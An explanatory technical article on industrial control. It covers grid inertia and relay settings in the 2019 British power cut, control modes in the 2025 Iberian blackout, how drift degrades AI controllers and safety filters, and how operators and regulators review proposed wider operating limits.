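The British grid runs at 50 hertz as long as generators supply as much power as customers use. When a generator fails, the missing energy at first comes from the spinning mass of the remaining generators and motors, which slow down. Their stored energy E is proportional to the square of the frequency, so a shortfall ΔP changes the frequency at the rate

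df/dt = ΔP × f₀ / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency. Losing 1 gigawatt on a grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy changes the frequency by 0.125 hertz per second. With half the stored energy, the rate doubles to 0.25.

Small generators on local networks have relays that disconnect them when the frequency changes too fast, because this can mean that their part of the network has separated from the grid. Many older relays acted at 0.125 hertz per second, which suited a grid with more spinning mass, where an ordinary failure seldom changed the frequency so quickly. This setting is a protection threshold rather than a limit on commands, but it depends on an assumption about the grid, just as R depends on K and τ.

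At 4:52 pm on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. MacIver, Bell and Nedd (2021), in *An Analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB Transmission System Frequency Incident*, reconstructed what followed from published data and high-speed measurements. The grid lost this generation within about a second:

| Loss | Size | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators whose relays react to a jump in voltage angle | 150 MW | 150 MW |
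| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 MW | 887 MW |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford power station | 244 MW | 1,131 MW |
| Small generators whose relays react to the rate of change of frequency | about 430 MW | about 1,560 MW |

National Grid ESO, which then operated the grid, put the last loss at 350 megawatts in its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019).

The stored energy that afternoon was normal, between 212 and 220 gigawatt-seconds. With 1,131 megawatts lost, the formula gives about 0.13 hertz per second, just above the threshold. Losing only the wind farm and the turbine would have given 0.11 to 0.12, below it. The relays therefore acted because the loss was somewhat larger than the 1,000 megawatts the operator had planned for. But the setting had almost no margin left, since a grid with normal stored energy could exceed it so easily.

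The frequency fell to 49.1 hertz and had begun to recover when a second turbine at Little Barford tripped. At 48.8 hertz an automatic scheme cut off about 1.1 million customers, who all had power again within 45 minutes. The old relay setting was only one of the causes. MacIver and colleagues estimate that the fastest reserves delivered 86% of what the operator had bought. In their simulations, full delivery of all the reserves would have kept every customer connected, even with the old relays.

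The scheme that disconnected customers had also become much less effective as the grid changed. It switched off local lines with 931 megawatts of demand, but MacIver and colleagues calculate that this reduced the net load on the grid by only about 330 megawatts. The same lines probably carried some 600 megawatts of small generators, which were disconnected too.

### Changing 50,000 settings

Engineers already knew that the relay setting was out of date. New rules for generators above 5 megawatts date from 2014, and the owners had applied them by 2018, according to *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by E3C, a committee of government, regulator and industry. A programme for smaller generators started only in 2019. E3C found that the relays had worked as intended, but that more generation disconnected than expected, which raised the concern that some owners were using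 incorrect settings.

*Accelerated loss of mains protection change programme stakeholder event*, a presentation by the local network company Electricity North West, puts the scale of the work at about 50,000 sites with 15 gigawatts of capacity. The new setting was 1 hertz per second with a delay of half a second. Relays that could not take this setting needed replacing or, at some types of site, disconnecting. The deadline was September 2022, according to Electricity North West's *Accelerated loss of mains (LoM) change programme*. After the fourth round of funding applications, National Grid ESO reported that too few owners of the most sensitive relays had come forward. A company that copies one limit into the controllers of many plants could face the same problem on a smaller scale, and needs a list of every place that uses the limit.

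The wider setting allowed the grid to run with less spinning mass. The *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) from NESO, National Grid ESO's successor, records that the minimum stored energy fell from 140 to 120 gigawatt-seconds during 2024, and proposes lowering it to 102. If the largest expected loss, 1,800 megawatts, occurs, the grid needs 90 gigawatt-seconds after the failure to keep frequency from changing faster than 0.5 hertz per second. The failed unit takes about 12 with it, so the grid needs about 102 beforehand.

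With 102 gigawatt-seconds of inertia, losing 1 gigawatt would change the frequency by about 0.25 hertz per second, twice the old threshold. Any generator that still had the old setting would disconnect. The new minimum therefore depends on the relay programme having reached nearly all generators, and on the largest loss staying at 1,800 megawatts.

### Fixed control modes in the 2025 Iberian blackout

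On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after rising voltage disconnected one group of generators after another. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the investigation from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, finds no single cause. One factor was how Spanish wind and solar plants controlled their reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing work and strongly affects voltage.

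The plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output. They absorbed reactive power, which held the voltage down. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose, but this control mode did not respond to voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in the last minute or so before the collapse. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, this would reduce absorption by about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) while the voltage was already climbing.

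Some plants had no ramp limit. ENTSO-E compares the speed of their output changes to that of switching equipment on or off. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) gives the example of solar plants that reduce output quickly when prices turn negative. Owners who respond to the same price act together, like the two valves on the tank, even if each follows its own rules.

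A ramp limit would have given operators and automatic equipment more time, but with the same control mode the voltage would eventually have risen just as much. The investigators recommend both smoother changes in output and control that responds to voltage. Their simulations also show that more spinning mass, the quantity that mattered in Britain, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. Some generators also broke the rules by disconnecting at lower voltages than allowed.

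### What drift does to a learned controller

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC describe model drift as a loss of accuracy when a model receives data that its training data did not represent. They name changes to the production process as one cause.

Consider a controller that has learned to remove the whole error in one step. If the plant's gain was g₀ during training and is now g, each step turns an error e into

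e_next = (1 − g/g₀) × e

With the plant's original gain, the error disappears in one step. If the gain has risen by half, the error changes sign and halves in size at every step, so the plant swings but settles. At twice the original gain it swings indefinitely, and above that the swings grow until the command reaches its limits. A controller that corrects only half the error per step stays stable until the gain reaches four times its original value. Developers can encourage smaller corrections by varying the gain in the training simulator, but this makes control slower when the plant has not changed.

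Drift can also move the plant into states that the training data hardly cover. Durkin and colleagues explain why this is particularly risky for controllers trained on old records. During training, the program repeatedly estimates the value of the best command in the next state, including commands never tried there. It has no data to correct its estimates for untried commands, and because it takes the highest estimate, it tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose ten untried commands are each worth 50 points, and the estimates have random errors of about 10 points. The highest estimate will average about 65.

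Some training methods avoid this by valuing only commands that appear in the records. The controller is then less likely to choose bad commands that look good, but it still cannot learn how the plant has changed since the records were made. Durkin and colleagues took their training records and their tests from the same simulated reactor, so their scores measure how well a controller copes with unfamiliar states but not how well it copes with an ageing plant.

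### Outdated models in safety filters

A model-based filter, which is supposed to catch the controller's errors, can also become inaccurate as the plant changes. At a net inflow of 10%, the tank filter that allowed for recovery reserved 3.6% of room, an amount proportional to the gain. If the true gain is now 0.03 but the filter still uses 0.02, the tank needs 5.4%. The filter can then start closing the valve too late, and the level passes its limit by 1.8%.

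Optimisation makes this worse because a controller rewarded for keeping a tank fuller will operate close to the filter's boundary much of the time. An error in that boundary then affects ordinary operation as well as rare emergencies. If the developers trained the controller in a simulator with the same outdated gain, the controller and the filter will err in the same direction. The filter's record of changed commands may even look reassuring, because the controller seldom issues a command that the filter classifies as unsafe.

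In Lim and colleagues' 2025 reactor simulation, an inaccurate model allowed a temperature violation. Measurements from real grids show that such errors can be large. MacIver and colleagues report that the Australian operator cut its estimate of how much demand falls with frequency from 3% per hertz to 1%. In the British event, the usual assumption of 2.5% meant about 540 megawatts of relief over the first ten seconds. At 1%, it would have been about 220 megawatts, so a model using 2.5% would have underestimated the reserves needed by over 300 megawatts.

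Their own tests supported the British figure. They focused on the moment the second turbine tripped, because the size of that loss was known exactly and the operator's reserves had already acted. The fall in frequency then depended mainly on the stored energy and the response of demand. No other combination of values they tried reproduced the measurements as well. Engineers can look for similar moments in a plant, when a known disturbance occurs and little else is changing.

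### Detecting drift from prediction errors

The most direct check is to compare the model's predictions with what the plant did. Suppose the tank's valve is 5% too far open for a minute. The level should rise by 6% if K = 0.02 and by 9% if K = 0.03. If the measured rise has a random error of half a percent, one minute of data is enough to detect the change.

A good controller rarely lets the valve stray that far. At an offset of 0.5%, the two predictions are 0.6% and 0.9%, and the program would need to average about 25 such minutes to reduce the random error to 0.1%. Steady control can therefore hide drift, and engineers may need to make small deliberate changes to measure the gain. The response time is even harder to measure because it does not show in normal operation, so somebody has to time the shut-off valve in a test.

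The comparison also fails if the sensor has drifted, because the measurement used as the standard is then wrong. CISA and its partners advise training operators to check AI outputs against other sources, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. To make model drift visible, they also recommend logging the inputs and outputs of AI components and setting safe operating bounds for devices.

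The agencies write that owners can move from fixed software thresholds to anomaly detection, in which a program looks for unusual behaviour, as their methods mature. This can find subtler faults, but a detector that learns what is normal from recent data can miss slow drift. If a sensor drifts by 0.05% a day and the program compares each reading with the average of the past 30 days, the difference never exceeds about 0.75%. An alarm set at 2% would not sound, even though the sensor would be off by about 18% after a year. The fixed thresholds therefore have to stay in place alongside the detector.

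False alarms limit how sensitive any of these checks can be. A program that tests for drift once an hour runs 8,760 tests a year. If one test in a thousand gives a false alarm and the plant really drifts once a year, about nine alarms in ten are false. The guidance asks owners to compare false positives with the rate of real events, and warns that too many false alarms distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

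### Narrower limits and a return to conventional control

An engineer who is unsure of K and τ can calculate the rate limit from the worst values that are still plausible:

| Possible increase in both gain and response time | Permitted rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28% per second |
| 10% | 0.21% per second |
| 25% | 0.14% per second |
| 50% | 0.08% per second |

Software could automatically tighten the limit as the time since the last test grows and relax it after a new measurement. But slower valves take longer to correct a disturbance, and smaller movements make the gain harder to estimate. Tightening can also be dangerous when, for example, the reactor's heat exchanger fouls and the cooling valve needs a higher maximum. An automatic rule should therefore tighten limits only in the unsafe direction.

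When the uncertainty becomes too large, the plant can return to conventional control. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to set thresholds for this in advance, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements, but they give no figures. For the tank, a reasonable threshold would be the highest gain that the safety analysis covers. If the analysis covers K up to 0.025 and the latest estimate is 0.027, the tank returns to conventional control, even if the AI still appears to be controlling it well.

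Conventional control is a safe fallback only if someone has checked it against the changed plant. A PID loop tuned for the old gain may oscillate too, and it relies on the same faulty gauge and sticking valve as the AI. The operators may also be out of practice, a risk the guidance raises. In Britain, the fallback was to disconnect customers, and the growth of small generators had reduced its effect by almost two thirds without anyone altering it. The agencies advise owners to add the AI's new failure states to their existing safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. Such procedures need to be tested regularly on the real plant.

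Engineers should recalculate K, τ and the margin after each plant change, such as a new pump, feed or valve, to catch another group of problems. Slow changes such as fouling don't happen on a particular date that could prompt a review, so limits that depend on them need an expiry date, like the pressure curves for ageing reactor vessels. An unexpected trip is also a useful time for a review. After the Iberian blackout, according to Power Magazine, the investigators recommended routine checks whenever a generator disconnects unexpectedly in normal operation, so that faulty settings are found before a major disturbance.

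The agencies also recommend updating AI models with new plant data. This can correct for a real change in the plant, but if a sensor has drifted, the model learns the sensor's error. Retraining also changes the controller, so earlier test results become weak evidence of how it will behave. The owner has to find out what changed before deciding whether to retrain the model, repair the equipment or recalculate the limit.

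### Limits taken from past good runs

Suppliers have begun to automate the choice of operating limits. Control Global's *AI reduces time-to-value in advanced process control* (2026) describes a program that Honeywell, a large supplier of control systems, is developing to find a plant's "golden operating envelope". It works in four stages:

1. It monitors the feed to detect a change in operating conditions.
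2. It searches the plant's history for periods with similar conditions.
3. It picks the run that scored highest on the plant's objective, such as profit or yield.
4. It takes the highest and lowest value of each variable in that run and recommends them to the operator as limits.

Jaideep Bhattacharya, a Honeywell director, told a users' conference that early tests suggest yield improvements of up to 3%. Without the method, an engineer would have to reset the limits by hand whenever the feedstock changed.

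The best run may be an unsafe model for the next one, because it may have scored highest when the equipment was clean or the weather cool. Suppose the reactor's best run came just after someone had cleaned the heat exchanger, and the cooling valve stayed between 45% and 55%. Months later, fouling has reduced the cooling to 8 kilowatts per percent of valve opening, and the reactor needs the valve at about 62%. A recommended maximum of 55% would leave the reactor 60 kilowatts short of cooling, and its temperature would rise by 1.8 °C per minute. To avoid this, the search would have to match the condition of the equipment as well as the feed.

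A single good run also contains few disturbances, so its highest and lowest values don't show what the controller would need if a pump failed. The program can reasonably use them as targets for normal operation, but in an upset the controller must be able to go beyond them, up to limits set by a safety analysis.

### Who approves a wider limit

Honeywell's program and the company's existing assistant both leave the decision to the operator. The assistant suggests corrective actions when a constraint holds back a controller. It may suggest widening a limit, and the operator can accept, reject or change the proposed limit before the controller receives it. In Bhattacharya's example, the software suggests raising a reflux limit to 250 and the operator chooses 240.

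This check is useful for a single suggestion but weak for a long series. The operator sees the benefit of a wider limit immediately and usually lacks the calculation behind the old one. Twelve successive 5% increases, each of which looks small, widen a limit by 80%. The search for the best past run could add to this widening, because the most profitable run will often come from a period when the limits were wide, and its values then become the next recommendation.

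NESO's plan to reduce the grid's stored energy received much closer scrutiny. NESO had done the calculation itself, though it would also operate the grid with less margin and expected the change to save £96 million a year. It hired the consultancy Accenture to test the process, but NESO's own assurance team prepared the test criteria. NESO also excluded validation of the model's code from the test because it would have caused a long delay.

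The regulator, Ofgem, then commissioned a separate review from Keith Bell, one of the three researchers who had reconstructed the 2019 power cut. According to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026), Ofgem decided, based on that review and the industry's comments, that it could not approve the plan. It asked for clearer evidence that the simulations matched reality, more detail on the assumptions and a new plan for introducing the change.

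NESO answered with two kinds of evidence. Another consultancy had rebuilt the frequency simulation in separate software and obtained the same results, which shows that the program solves its equations correctly. NESO also compared the simulation with a real disturbance on 14 March 2025 and found a close match when the simulation used the stored energy recorded at the time. Only a comparison with a real disturbance can reveal an outdated assumption, and one disturbance cannot test every condition. The revised plan therefore lowers the minimum in stages, with the grid's performance measured at each one, and allows the operator to pause or reverse the change.

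A plant owner could apply the same procedure to an AI controller's envelope. The software may propose a wider limit with supporting reasons, but an engineer who does not benefit from the extra production should recalculate the limit from current measurements of gain, response time and margin. If the AI cannot change the outermost limits, operators can accept its suggestions within them during a shift, but any change to those limits has to go through the plant's formal review.
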